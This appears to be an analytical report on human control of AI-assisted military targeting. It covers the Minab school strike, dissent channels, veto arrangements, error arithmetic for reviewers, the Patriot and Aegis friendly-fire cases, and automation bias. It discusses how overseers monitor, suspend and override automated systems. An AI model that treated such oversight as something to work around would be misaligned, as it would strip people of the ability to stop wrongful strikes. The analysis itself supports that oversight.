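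The better evidence suggests that people made the mistake. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) quotes former military officials and people familiar with the bombing who blame the analysts responsible for the target lists. They describe the compound as a deliberate target, meaning one chosen well in advance, and think it probably came from a list that Central Command has kept for decades. The old data is enough to explain the error without AI.

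Albergotti also argues that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because an internet search could have turned up the school, which Reuters found in a scan of Iranian business listings. But this applies only to software that searches outside the database. A model given only the old entry would still label the building a naval facility. While the investigation remains secret, nobody can conclude, as Albergotti does, that the early suspicion of AI was wrong. AI could have contributed indirectly by helping planners schedule targets faster than analysts could recheck them, although nobody has shown that this happened at Minab.

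According to The New Arab's account of the CNN report, the alerts about old intelligence were embedded in the platform the Pentagon uses to develop targets. If the platform produced them automatically, the commanders who went ahead overrode a correct automated assessment.

Lack of time doesn't fully explain that decision. Twenty analysts spending fifty minutes on each target could recheck 1,000 targets in under five days, even with breaks, and the senators point out that the administration had spent weeks planning the war. But the full list was probably much longer than 1,000, and The New Arab reports that analysts were unable to update everything before the strikes began. If most entries carried the same warning, commanders would also have learned very little from it about which ones were dangerous.

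### Where the override failed

The analyst's note and the later warnings were two separate chances to take the school off the list. The table follows each through the six steps of an override, assuming the unnamed sources are right.

| Step | The analyst's note, 2019 | The warnings about old data, before the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Notice a reason for doubt | Succeeded: the analyst saw that the site had changed | Succeeded: the platform showed that the intelligence was old |
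| Check it | Unknown | Failed: nobody obtained current information on this site |
| Raise it | Failed: the note stayed in an unlinked tool | Succeeded: the warnings reached senior commanders |
| Decide | Not reached | Failed: commanders went ahead |
| Reverse the action | Not reached: no strike was planned yet | Not reached |
| Correct the record | Failed: later reviews left the entry unchanged | Failed: the entry was still wrong on the day |

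Linking the tools would have fixed the first failure but not the second, because commanders who were willing to bypass warnings about old data could have bypassed another. Still, a note that a building looks like a school is much harder to dismiss than a notice that its file needs updating, and the planners would have known which target to check. A visible note would probably have saved the school if someone had read it before the missiles were launched.

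Kaine (2026), one of the senators who signed the July letter, later wrote separately to Hegseth to ask what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what procedures exist for reviewing the target afterwards. The Pentagon had until 14 August to answer. In a good answer, it would name the person who receives such a report and say whether the target can still be struck in the meantime.

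### The unpublished investigation

Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command ordered an investigation in March, and a general from outside the command led it. The general submitted a report in April, but Central Command kept it for further review. A US official told CNN that the review took time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

After a notable strike, the military normally has analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant imagery and intelligence to establish what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission. Cohen's sources said that by early July nobody had ordered this review. The US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it.

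That has some justification, because the DIA reportedly supplied the outdated data and would have been examining its own work. But the sources also said Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what the investigators learned from interviews, while American forces were still striking Iran. If other entries in the database had the same fault, the planners using them needed to know about it at once, though they didn't need to know who was to blame.

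Congress has tried to force the report's release. The 25 senators set a deadline of 20 July. A defence bill would withhold much of Hegseth's travel budget until the Pentagon hands over its unredacted investigations of civilian harm, including the one on Minab, according to the Associated Press (2026). By contrast, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details less than a month after an American missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021.

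By mid-October, seven and a half months after the strike, the report was still secret. Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) said the Pentagon planned to withhold it until after the midterm elections. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), citing Bloomberg, added that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before 3 November, and that the report had been nearly finished for months.

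### Standing routes for disagreement

Governments have long had formal ways for officials to disagree, but designed them for policy and written analysis, where a decision can take weeks.

| Route | Who can use it | Who must answer | By when | Fast enough for a strike? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dissent in a US intelligence estimate | An agency | Nobody, but every reader of the estimate sees it | On publication | No, estimates take weeks or months |
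| State Department dissent channel | An individual employee | The department's policy planning staff | Normally 30 to 60 working days | No |
| Analytic ombudsman | An individual analyst | The ombudsman, who can't change the assessment | No fixed deadline | No |
| British "reasonable challenge" | Anyone involved in the work | Whoever is leading it | No fixed deadline | Yes, if the person with the doubt is present |

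National intelligence estimates are the US intelligence agencies' joint judgements on major questions. An agency that disagrees can have its view printed in the estimate. The October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons said that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented, writing that the evidence did not make a compelling case. The bureau was right, and anyone who read the full estimate could see its objection.

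The dissent didn't change the main judgement, and it carried less weight outside the original document. A public version of the estimate, released the same month, omitted the names of the agencies that disagreed. An analyst also can't insert a dissent alone, because the agency has to adopt it. But showing a dissent beside the judgement it disputes would suit a target list very well. If the list had shown "one analyst believes this is a school" beside the entry for the Minab compound, planners would have seen it without searching another system.

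An individual State Department employee can send a message objecting to a policy through the department's dissent channel, which dates from the Vietnam War. The policy planning staff pass the message to the secretary of state and other senior officials. Under the channel's long-standing rules, the staff should acknowledge it within two working days and normally give a full reply within 30 to 60 working days.

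The time the rules allow for a reply is too long even for some diplomatic crises. On 13 July 2021, staff at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could soon collapse. The Taliban took the city on 15 August, after 23 working days. Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, said he had read the message and replied to it, but the rules would have allowed the reply to come after the city had fallen.

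A US law of 2004 requires the director of national intelligence to appoint an ombudsman to whom analysts can bring concerns about bias or political pressure. Analysts can therefore raise a concern without going through a superior who is part of the problem. The process is rarely quick. For example, the ombudsman's report on how agencies had handled foreign threats to the November 2020 election reached the Senate in January 2021. An ombudsman could investigate why a unit keeps ignoring notes about its targets, but an analyst with a doubt about tonight's list would have to raise it with someone else.

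Sir John Chilcot's inquiry into the Iraq war reported in 2016 that officials had let ingrained beliefs about Iraq's weapons go untested. Britain's defence ministry then developed guidance on "reasonable challenge", which encourages staff of any rank to question assumptions and asks leaders to invite such questions and take them seriously. The guidance describes how people should behave but doesn't set up a procedure with a deadline.

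A spoken objection can work within minutes, because someone at a planning meeting can say that a picture looks old. But the person with the doubt has to be there. The analyst who wrote about Minab in 2019 may not have known, seven years later, that planners were choosing targets from the same entry. At that meeting, the planners could have learned of the objection only from a note on the record.

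### An objection with a deadline

A targeting cell could combine a visible dissent with a much shorter deadline. Suppose the analyst enters an objection to targeting the warehouse at half past four, and the list closes at six. The objection appears beside the confidence score on every screen that shows the target. The chief has half an hour to accept it or write down why the target should stay. If the chief does neither, the objection goes to the deputy, and if nobody has answered by six, the target moves to the next day's list.

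The loss from this rule depends on how often the objections are mistaken and how much a delay matters. Suppose analysts object to 40 of 1,000 nominations and are right about 10 of the 40. In the worst case, nobody answers the objections, all 40 targets wait, and the 30 real ones disappear overnight. If a wrong strike again counts as 20 times as bad as losing a real target, the cell loses 30 units and avoids 200 units of harm. If the targets were fixed, such as warehouses and bridges, most of the 30 would still be there in the morning, so the loss would be far smaller.

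The same rule would be dangerous on a ship under missile attack, which may have less than a minute to respond. If ignoring a real missile is 20 times as bad as firing at a false alarm, waiting on those 40 objections would avoid 10 units of harm and cause 600. The crew needs a rule that lets it fire unless someone with authority stops it in time.

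## Who can stop or reverse a decision

Even a timely objection changes nothing unless somebody has the power to act on it. Armed forces divide that power in several ways, which differ in what happens when people disagree or when nobody answers.

### Six ways to divide the power to stop

| Arrangement | If people disagree | If nobody answers in time |
|---|---|---|
| One commander decides | The commander's view prevails | A new strike waits, but an approved one goes ahead |
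| Two people must both agree | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |
| A reviewer has a veto | The reviewer can block the action | It goes ahead, unless the rules require the reviewer's signature |
| An adviser can only object | The commander decides | It goes ahead without the advice |
| Hard cases go to a higher level | The senior official decides | The case waits |
| A standing team argues the opposite | Whoever receives the argument decides | The existing assessment stands |

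In a busy targeting cell, the rule for what happens when nobody responds may settle more cases than the rule for what happens when someone objects, because silence is more common than open disagreement. From the late 1950s, US Air Force nuclear bombers that took off on a warning flew towards the Soviet Union but turned back at a set point unless they received a coded order to continue, so a crew with a broken radio would not attack. In an ordinary air strike, the crew already has its orders, so the attack goes ahead if the radio fails.

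Whether requiring two people to agree adds caution depends on what they must agree to do. Two American officers must turn their keys together to launch a land-based nuclear missile, so either can prevent a launch. A targeting cell could likewise let either of two reviewers remove a target. If it instead required both to agree before removing one, stopping a strike would be harder.

Suppose again that 50 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and that two reviewers, working independently, each catch 60 per cent of the wrong ones and reject 2 per cent of the correct ones. The results are as follows.

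| Rule | Wrong targets that get through | Correct targets lost | Total cost if both errors are equally bad | Total cost if a wrong strike is 20 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20 | 19 | 39 | 419 |
| Either of two can remove a target | 8 | 38 | 46 | 198 |
| Both must agree to remove it | 32 | Fewer than 1 | 32 | 640 |

A commander who considers a wrong strike far worse than a missed launcher should let either reviewer stop a strike. If the two errors are equally bad, it is better to require both reviewers to agree before removing a target. Adding a second reviewer will change the results much less if the two share a screen and a database, because they will miss many of the same errors.

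A veto can also apply to only one country's forces. NATO countries appoint "red card holders", who can keep their country's aircraft out of a strike, but the commander can then offer the target to another country. In conference slides, Durhin (2021), a NATO legal adviser, distinguished advice from decision and listed the adviser who is also a red card holder among the difficulties. Such a lawyer can refuse a strike on behalf of their own country but can only advise the NATO commander.

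### How a target gets approved

Two targeting manuals, the US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) and NATO's *AJP-3.9*, set out much the same chain of approval. Software can now help at almost every step.

| Step | Who does it | What software can do | Who can stop the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominate | Analysts and subordinate commands | Find objects in images, rank them and fill in the file | Staff who check the file's quality |
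| Vet (optional in the US) | Intelligence agencies | Search for relevant reports | Nobody, because the agencies can only warn |
| Validate | A board with operations, intelligence and legal staff | Compare the target with the no-strike list | The board |
| Choose a weapon and estimate civilian harm | Weaponeers and certified analysts | Propose weapons and calculate damage | Nobody directly, but a high estimate sends the target to a higher level |
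| Approve | The joint commander or a delegate | Put the targets in order and schedule them | The commander |
| Carry out | Operations staff and crews | Track the target and plan the route | The commander or the crew |

Military lawyers advise throughout, and NATO wants them involved from the beginning. They can ask for more intelligence, but the commander is responsible for the decision.

Under the American manual, vetting is for targets that the commander thinks analysts may have misidentified or that civilians may also use. The Joint Chiefs advise against vetting every target, because that would strain the agencies and take attention from the riskiest ones. They say the agencies' responses "do not restrict a commander's authority to engage a target", so the commander keeps that authority whether the agencies send a warning or don't reply.

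A validation board may accept a target but restrict what forces can do to it, for example by ruling out cluster munitions. Anyone who wants to go beyond the restriction has to wait for approval from the headquarters that set it. NATO also requires each restriction to state how long it lasts and who can lift it. An analyst with a partly confirmed doubt about a warehouse might do better to ask for a restriction than for removal, since the target would stay on the list but nobody could strike it without a further decision.

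If the expected civilian harm exceeds the regional command's limit, the case automatically goes to the defence secretary or the president. The Joint Chiefs forbid staff to settle such cases by numbers alone. But the referral depends on the same records used to nominate the target. If the database lists a school as part of a naval base, the estimate will probably leave out the children, and the case will not be referred.

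The commander can approve the list of targets, reject it or change it. With 1,000 targets a day, nobody at that level can study each one. The manual also warns that removing one seemingly isolated target may make the whole list ineffective, which gives commanders a reason to keep doubtful targets on it. That warning is sensible for an air defence network, where one surviving radar can guide many missiles, but it is a poor reason to keep a warehouse on the list.

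After approval, staff are supposed to keep checking that each target is where they thought it was and still matters, and they can cancel the strike. For dynamic targets, one aircraft with good sensors may find, identify and attack the target after what the Joint Chiefs call a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process". In NATO, a commander can delegate the authority to approve strikes to lower levels of command if the rules permit, depending on the type of target and the risk to civilians.

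Software has mainly sped up the steps before these stops, all of which formally remain in place. Ben Kimon (2026) reports in *Military Intelligence moves to the battlefield* that new Israeli tools significantly shorten the time between identifying a target and directing fire at it. NATO has also bought Maven. Validation boards have less time for each target unless they meet more often.

### Israel's devil's advocates

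For five decades, an Israeli army review department has challenged the assessments of the country's military intelligence service. The army set it up after the service failed to foresee the Egyptian and Syrian attack of October 1973, on the recommendation of the Agranat Commission, which investigated the failure. The department's nickname, Ipcha Mistabra, is an Aramaic phrase meaning roughly "the opposite is more likely". Its staff can write to senior officials, but they can't order anyone to act.

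INSS's *Intelligence Supervision*, a review of a 2023 history of the department, describes several obstacles. Analysts often word their conclusions too vaguely for anyone to challenge. Harsh criticism damages relations with them, and reviewers may then be left out of everyday discussions. The department is also tiny compared with the organisation it checks. According to the history, the flood of digital information is widening this gap, while reviewers fall behind technically and their colleagues place more trust in automation. The history also found that the department works best when the intelligence chief trusts the person who runs it, which makes it weakest under a chief who dislikes being contradicted. The history is a sympathetic account and has an introduction by the head of military intelligence.

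The department warned of a confrontation before Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report about a letter that the head of the department wrote that December. He recalled that his notes of 21 and 26 September, which went to decision-makers in the army and the government, challenged the view that Hamas wanted quiet. He made the same case at two meetings, one attended by the head of military intelligence. He had argued that Hamas would soon start a confrontation because Israel and Saudi Arabia were growing closer and Hamas's rival, the Palestinian Authority, was recovering.

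He wrote the letter after the attack, but the notes were dated and many people had read them, so others could check the claim. A harder problem is that people whose job is to argue the opposite tend to predict war whenever their colleagues predict calm. A commander therefore learns very little from the objection itself and can learn more only from the reasons for it. In this case the reported reasons were political and didn't include a date or a plan of attack.

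Other people in the same service had better evidence. *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views* (Hanauer and Connell, 2024) quotes a sergeant who emailed senior intelligence officers shortly before the attack. The sergeant wrote that Hamas had rehearsed a detailed plan to invade and that "It is no longer a plan only on paper". A lieutenant colonel responded to the sergeant's warnings, "It sounds imaginary to me." So even a sincere dissenter with good evidence failed to persuade a superior. Sending every rejected warning from junior staff to the review department might have helped, because the department had a way to reach senior officials.

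The department questioned the central assumption four times in a week, so The Cipher Brief's *One Year Later Lessons from Israel’s October 7 Intelligence Failures* seems too broad in concluding that Israel had no effective process for questioning assumptions. Israel lacked a rule obliging anyone to act on the department's findings. Space War reported that an Israeli expert committee later found the army had not taken the necessary steps to raise its readiness, despite the warning. Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, puts more weight on attitudes, such as groupthink, contempt for the enemy and too much confidence in technology.

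An army could require commanders to take some precaution after such a warning unless they put their reasons for refusing in writing. The precaution has to be cheap. Israel raised its readiness in the spring of 1973 for an attack that didn't come, and the expense is often cited as a reason it hesitated in October. Moving a few companies closer to a fence for a week costs far less than calling up reservists, so an army could afford to do it even if many warnings were false.

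### Assigned and sincere dissent in experiments

Laboratory studies suggest that people respond less to someone assigned to disagree than to someone who sincerely disagrees. In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (2001), Nemeth, Brown and Rogers compared people who faced a sincere dissenter with those who faced someone playing the role. Sincere dissenters prompted more original thinking, while role-players tended to make others think of more reasons for the view they already held.

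Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, studied 201 employees and managers in groups of three. Each group made a business decision and could ask for more information. Groups whose members all agreed at the start mostly asked for material that supported their choice. Including someone who truly disagreed reduced this bias more than appointing a devil's advocate did.

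Appointing a devil's advocate can still be better than nothing. Schwenk (1990) pooled earlier experiments and found that people made better decisions with a devil's advocate than with only an expert's recommendation. That comparison is relevant to an analyst working alone with a ranked list. But the experiments were short, the stakes were low, and nobody had to keep contradicting the same colleagues for years.

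A chief who wants a target list challenged should first look for someone who already doubts part of it. An analyst who thinks a listed warehouse holds frozen fish will probably argue against targeting it better than a colleague assigned to object. If nobody has doubts, the chief can still appoint someone to object, preferably with time to look for new evidence as well as new arguments.

### Recalling an order

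The weapon determines how late a commander can call off a strike. A pilot can turn back at any time before releasing a bomb. Newer versions of the Tomahawk cruise missile can receive a new aim point in flight. They fly at about 880 kilometres an hour, so a commander has roughly an hour to redirect one fired from 900 kilometres away. Nobody can recall an intercontinental ballistic missile after launch.

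The American manual requires that the people carrying out an order receive and understand it. A recall needs the same care, so operations staff should assume that it has failed until the crew repeats it back. They also need to know who else has acted on the original order. If planners have given the same target to a backup aircraft and nobody tells its crew about the cancellation, recalling the first aircraft will not stop the attack.

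### Suspending one function

Sometimes a software fault affects many targets. Suppose a cell discovers that an image-recognition model has been labelling refrigerated lorries as missile transporters. Switching off all of Maven would also take away the map, the messages and the no-strike list. Suspending that one model would be better, but it would only prevent new mistakes. If 140 targets already on the target list depend on the model's labels, someone has to find them and put them on hold. That is possible only if the system records which model and version contributed to each nomination.

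Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, propose a design that would let operators replace a model or return to an earlier version without rebuilding everything around it. The models sit in a separate layer and produce analysis in a standard format. The armed force controls the software that decides which model handles a task, when a case goes to a more senior person and what happens if a model is unavailable. The design also keeps a model's output from triggering an attack directly. Wei and Shu are mainly worried about suppliers that withdraw or change their models, but the same separation would also help when a model starts making mistakes. They haven't tested the design.

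After a partial suspension, people can also be wrong about what is still running. In March 2003 an American Patriot air defence battery shot down a British jet, and the army then kept Patriot launchers on standby to prevent them from firing automatically. In *Army of None* (2018), Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes what happened on 2 April. A battery detected what looked like an incoming missile, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready", intending only to prepare them. But the software was still in automatic mode, so the launchers fired and killed a US Navy pilot. Suspending the automatic mode would have been safer than blocking only the last step.

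### Working without the system

Commanders will hesitate to switch off a faulty system if they have no other way to do the job. Wei and Shu point out that a system that stops when a model fails may be safer than one that keeps running, but it leaves a force with no replacement unable to continue the task.

Without the software, a cell could plan far fewer strikes. Sankar's claim that planning 1,000 strikes once took 50 people two weeks implies between four and just over eight hours of work per strike, depending on whether they worked eight-hour weekdays or twelve hours every day. At that rate, twenty people on twelve-hour shifts could plan about 30 to 60 strikes a day by hand. Even three times that number would be far short of 1,000. The commander therefore has to decide in advance which targets come first when the software is off. Planning strikes against threats to the force's own troops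 might take up the entire day.

A fallback cell would need at least:

- analysts who can identify a building or vehicle in raw imagery, and who know where to look for information outside the target database
- someone certified to measure exact coordinates, and weaponeers who can choose a munition and estimate civilian harm without an automatic suggestion
- a lawyer, and a commander or deputy with the power to approve and cancel strikes
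- operations staff who can pass orders and recalls by radio or telephone
- a recent offline copy of the target list and the no-strike list, with a named person who keeps it up to date

Putting more intelligence specialists in the field should help units cope if a central system fails. Ben Kimon reports that Israel has doubled the number of intelligence officers in each battalion and given brigades their own experts in imagery, intercepted signals, human sources and public information, though the aim was to bring intelligence closer to the fighting.

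People lose skills that they don't use. The US Navy stopped teaching its officers to navigate by the stars in the 2000s and brought the training back about a decade later, partly because an enemy might jam satellite signals. A targeting cell could work without its software for one day a month, or about 3 per cent of its working days. In wartime it could have a few people plan a small sample of targets by hand. Comparing their choices with the software's would also show what the software had missed, which ordinary review of its list can't do.

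### The dispute over last-moment vetoes

All these arrangements let someone step in after the software has produced its assessment. Elise Annett and James Giordano of the US National Defense University think that is usually too late. In *Synthesized Command & Control* (Breaking Defense, 2026), they call the idea that a human should approve each strike "as obvious as it is wrong", because the narrowing of choice they described in *Losing the Loop* happens before a person sees a proposed strike. Asking a person to approve every earlier step as well would give up the speed that made the software attractive. They want commanders to build their intentions into the software beforehand.

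They describe this mathematically. A(f) stands for a system's behaviour at different frequencies. Low frequencies represent what changes slowly, such as the commander's aims and the limits set by policy, and high frequencies represent quick reactions to local events. People choose a weighting function, W(f), that strengthens some parts and dampens others. The behaviour that results is, in effect,

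S(f) = W(f) × A(f).

A commander might preserve the low frequencies in full and allow rapid reactions only within limits. For now, the formula is closer to a metaphor than an engineering method, because Annett and Giordano offer no test or worked example, and it is hard to see how an instruction such as "spare any building where children are present" becomes a weight on a frequency.

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, Michael Santoro, a professor of management at Santa Clara University, describes soldiers who see a white van after a report has linked one to a threat. They have to judge it by its movements, its timing and what is normal in the area. Santoro argues that if such cues are systematic enough to guide a person, engineers can in principle build them into a model, but if they amount to a tired soldier's intuition, they are a poor basis for a life-and-death decision.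 He argues that doctrine and law should settle how many missed threats to accept in order to avoid killing civilians, so that the answer doesn't vary with who is on duty.

Santoro would have people set the balance between the two kinds of error before deployment. During operations, they would watch for signs that the whole system was failing, such as a sudden change in what it attacks, and intervene if they saw any. They would not be the main safeguard against individual mistakes.

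A common argument for letting a person stop a strike is that rules can't foresee every case. Santoro answers that if a situation is too new for a model trained on a great deal of operational data, a single person under stress is unlikely to do better. That is a fair point about classifying a target, but the person may only need to notice something odd, such as a van driver waving a sheet, and wait. Even a small doubt justifies waiting when a wrong strike is much worse than a missed target. Engineers can also build software to stop when a case looks unfamiliar, but the computer that gave Petrov a false missile warning rated that warning as highly reliable.

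Rules can also fail when they are applied to wrong information. The American rule against striking schools apparently did not protect the school at Minab because the database entry was out of date, and better weights would not have corrected the entry. Until the missile hit, someone who knew about the school could have stopped the strike if they had been in touch with a person who could call it off.

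Santoro makes a strong case against relying on vetoes by operators who have almost no time and no more information than the system, but it doesn't apply to an analyst who has six hours, a telephone and a colleague who knows the city. Annett and Giordano don't reject all late checks. In the second part of *Losing the Loop*, published a week before the Breaking Defense article, they asked for mandatory human checkpoints whenever a decision crosses a set threshold of escalation.

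Monitoring for system-wide failure is also slow. Suppose the share of wrong nominations jumps from 1 to 5 per cent in a cell that handles 1,000 a day. Auditors thoroughly check 50 random nominations each day and raise the alarm if they find three or more errors. At the old error rate, they would raise a false alarm about once in ten weeks. At the new rate, they would take about two days on average to notice the problem. By then the software would have nominated nearly 90 more wrong targets than usual, which only checks on individual targets could stop.

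Deciding beforehand makes most sense in missile defence, where a ship's crew has no time to get a second opinion. The captain can decide hours earlier in which directions the system may fire by itself, the speeds and heights of the targets it may fire at, and whether it should fire or hold if nobody answers. The captain should also check whether an airliner's route crosses one of those areas before the system is switched on.

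## Why officials defer to the machine

Officials often let an automated assessment stand even when they have the authority and time to override it. Sometimes they are right to. Kahn (2025) notes in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the stick during a catapult launch from an American carrier, because the flight computer sets the angle of climb more reliably than they can. Deference becomes a problem when an official has good reason to doubt the machine and follows it anyway.

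### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The US Army's Patriot system tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors against them. In semi-automatic mode an operator must authorise each shot, while in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it. According to Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, American Patriot units had 11 engagements during the invasion of Iraq. Nine were against Iraqi ballistic missiles, and two destroyed friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

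The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The software labelled it an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars like the operators' own. FlightGlobal reports that the newly trained operators were monitoring up to 50 tracks and had less than a minute to decide, while Hawley says they had less than ten seconds. The operators fired, and both airmen died.

American investigators blamed the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the crew had followed procedure in "perceived self-defense" (*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004)). The British board of inquiry, whose findings the UK Ministry of Defence published, cited the transponder too, along with Patriot's classification criteria, its rules of engagement, its crews' training and the battery's isolation. The board thought the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft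 if the crew had waited, but waiting would have been a frightening risk for people who believed a missile was coming at them.

The second was a Navy F/A-18, which a Patriot battery shot down after an officer ordered the battery's launchers to "ready". According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), interference had produced a false missile track, and the interceptor's own seeker found the jet instead. An army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had failed to stop the engagement after launch. Hawley, an army psychologist with decades of Patriot experience, thought this unfair because the crews had done what the army trained them to do.

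The army had trained Patriot crews to defer to the system. Hawley says Patriot's culture emphasised "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." Crews practised routines instead of judgement. Operational tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training didn't cover this. After Patriot's apparent success in the 1991 Gulf War, the army even lowered the level of training and experience in its crews.

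Blind trust in the software was especially risky in that airspace. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted about 41,000 coalition flights and nine engagements of enemy missiles. If the software had misclassified only one flight in 4,000 as a missile, it would have produced about ten false reports, roughly as many as the real ones. A crew that believed every missile report would have been wrong about half the time.

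### Patriot and Aegis

In a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Kahn and colleagues contrast the army's Patriot system with Aegis, the navy's equivalent. The systems are alike, but the two services organised people around them differently.

| | Army Patriot in 2003 | Navy Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| What the software can do | Identify threats and fire unless a person stops it | The same |
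| Usual practice | Automatic mode by default | Sailors identify tracks themselves, even in automatic modes |
| People at the controls | Two in a van, sometimes poorly connected to headquarters | Several qualified sailors in a combat information centre |
| Training | Rote drills and trust in the system | Warnings that equipment may be faulty |
| Known shootdowns in error | A Tornado and an F/A-18 in 2003 | An Iranian airliner in 1988 and an F/A-18 in 2024 |

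Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's rules and training can create a bias towards the machine or towards the person, and that neither choice rules out disaster. The evidence for the army is strong, because several inquiries separately found that crews had learned to trust the software too much.

The comparison doesn't show that the navy's habits make wrongful shootdowns rarer. Nobody has counted how many chances each system had to make a mistake, and the Defense Science Board also blamed identification equipment that performed very poorly and batteries that were cut off from other sensors. More sceptical Patriot crews could not have fixed either problem. Distrust of equipment also doesn't necessarily make people hold fire. The 1991 navy manual that Kahn and colleagues quote warned sailors that the identification system might be malfunctioning, but still required them to assume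 a contact was an enemy if time was short and no correct reply came.

A later case also weakens the idea that Aegis crews are naturally sceptical. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea for an anti-ship missile and shot it down, then narrowly missed a second jet. The identification system had failed repeatedly for weeks, but the sailors on watch didn't know it was down, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) adds that the battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report of the engagement.

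After 2003 the army built a coordination centre for Patriot, modelled on the ones aboard the navy's Aegis cruisers, and tested it with new software in 2006. Hawley writes that shootdowns of simulated friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent". The test crews had again been poorly trained, so the trial suggests that copying the navy's layout without its training achieves little, but it doesn't prove the centre useless.

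### Pressure for speed and output

Commanders can encourage deference without ordering it. In the warehouse case, approving the target took one click, while checking it took fifty minutes. If the cell's chief is judged by the number of targets per shift, an analyst who checks looks slow, and the count leaves out the strikes the analyst prevents.

The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 deliberately adds to this pressure. In a memo to senior commanders, the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Pentagon, asked for arrangements with suppliers to field the latest frontier models, the most capable available, within 30 days of public release. A Barrier Removal Board meets monthly and can waive requirements that aren't set by statute. The memo lists test and evaluation among the "blockers". Officials are to measure projects' deployment speed, use and mission impact, and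 will base future funding mainly on the last two. Exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI may lose funding.

There is a serious case for adopting new models quickly. A year-old model may make more mistakes than a new one, and cutting errors from 5 per cent to 1 per cent can do more good than any reviewer. Units also discover a system's faults by using it. The memo argues that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said, "Speed defines victory in the AI era" (GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*).

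Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the barriers were overdue for removal, but they object that the Pentagon has not built up its capacity to test what it fields. Operators may trust a fluent recommendation too much, or learn from bad experiences to avoid the software altogether. They also report that the Pentagon missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations. They overstate one point by describing adoption within 30 days as a requirement, when the memo calls for the ability to deploy that quickly.

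Changing models often would make it hard for reviewers to learn what to distrust. If a cell changed models every month, a reviewer who gets one planted error a day would never complete 60 tests on the same model.

The choice of measures may matter more than the deadline. An analyst who rightly rejects a target doesn't improve the measures of speed or use, and improves the measure of mission impact only if someone counts avoided mistakes. The presidential memorandum of June 2026 also dropped layered reviews before deployment, according to Small Wars Journal. The memorandum calls for controllable AI, but Kane and Chaudhry say it didn't make any office responsible for it or fund it.

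### Loss of skill

People who no longer practise a task become less able to tell when a machine is doing it badly. A 2003 army briefing found that Patriot officers had trained mainly on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had "atrophied" (Government Executive, *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems*, 2003). Narrow training caused this as much as automation did.

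Medicine offers a more direct test. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without the AI found a precancerous growth in about 28 per cent of examinations before the clinics introduced it and 22 per cent afterwards. The study compared results over time without random assignment, so something else may have changed too, but a fall that large within months is worrying.

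Some skills fade faster than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a simulator with less and less automation. The pilots' hand flying held up fairly well, but they had more trouble keeping track of where they were and recognising that an instrument had failed. Overriding a machine depends on those mental skills, which a person can lose while still handling the controls well.

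Armies make this worse by moving people to new jobs. Hawley complains that Patriot operators still leave before they become truly proficient. Such a crew may defer because it has correctly judged that it can't do better than the machine, and telling it to be more assertive would only lead to more mistaken overrides.

### Conformity and unclear ownership

In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people judged which of three lines matched a fourth after hearing actors give the same wrong answer. They went along with the group about a third of the time, but far less often when a single actor gave the right answer.

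An automated assessment on a shared screen can shape discussion the way the first opinion in a meeting does. Vuletić (2026), in *Strategic Risks of AI-Enabled Automation*, argues that once software labels ambiguous data as hostile movement, each level of command treats the label as its reference point, even if the original signal was weak. The argument is theoretical and not backed by data, but it closely resembles what happened on the Vincennes, where the crew kept an early F-14 label after the evidence no longer supported it.

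Adding people doesn't necessarily reduce deference to the machine. *Automation Bias and Errors* (Skitka, Mosier and colleagues, 2000) found that two-person crews in a simulated cockpit followed wrong automated advice as often as people working alone. On the Gettysburg, a senior officer blamed a lack of "forceful backup", the navy's term for speaking up firmly when a colleague or superior is making a mistake.

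Shared work also makes it unclear whose job is to object. An analyst may assume the lawyer will catch a bad target, while the lawyer assumes the analyst has checked what the building is. The commander is formally responsible for the strike but sees only that both have approved it. Vuletić calls this a diffusion of responsibility, in which nobody has examined the whole decision.

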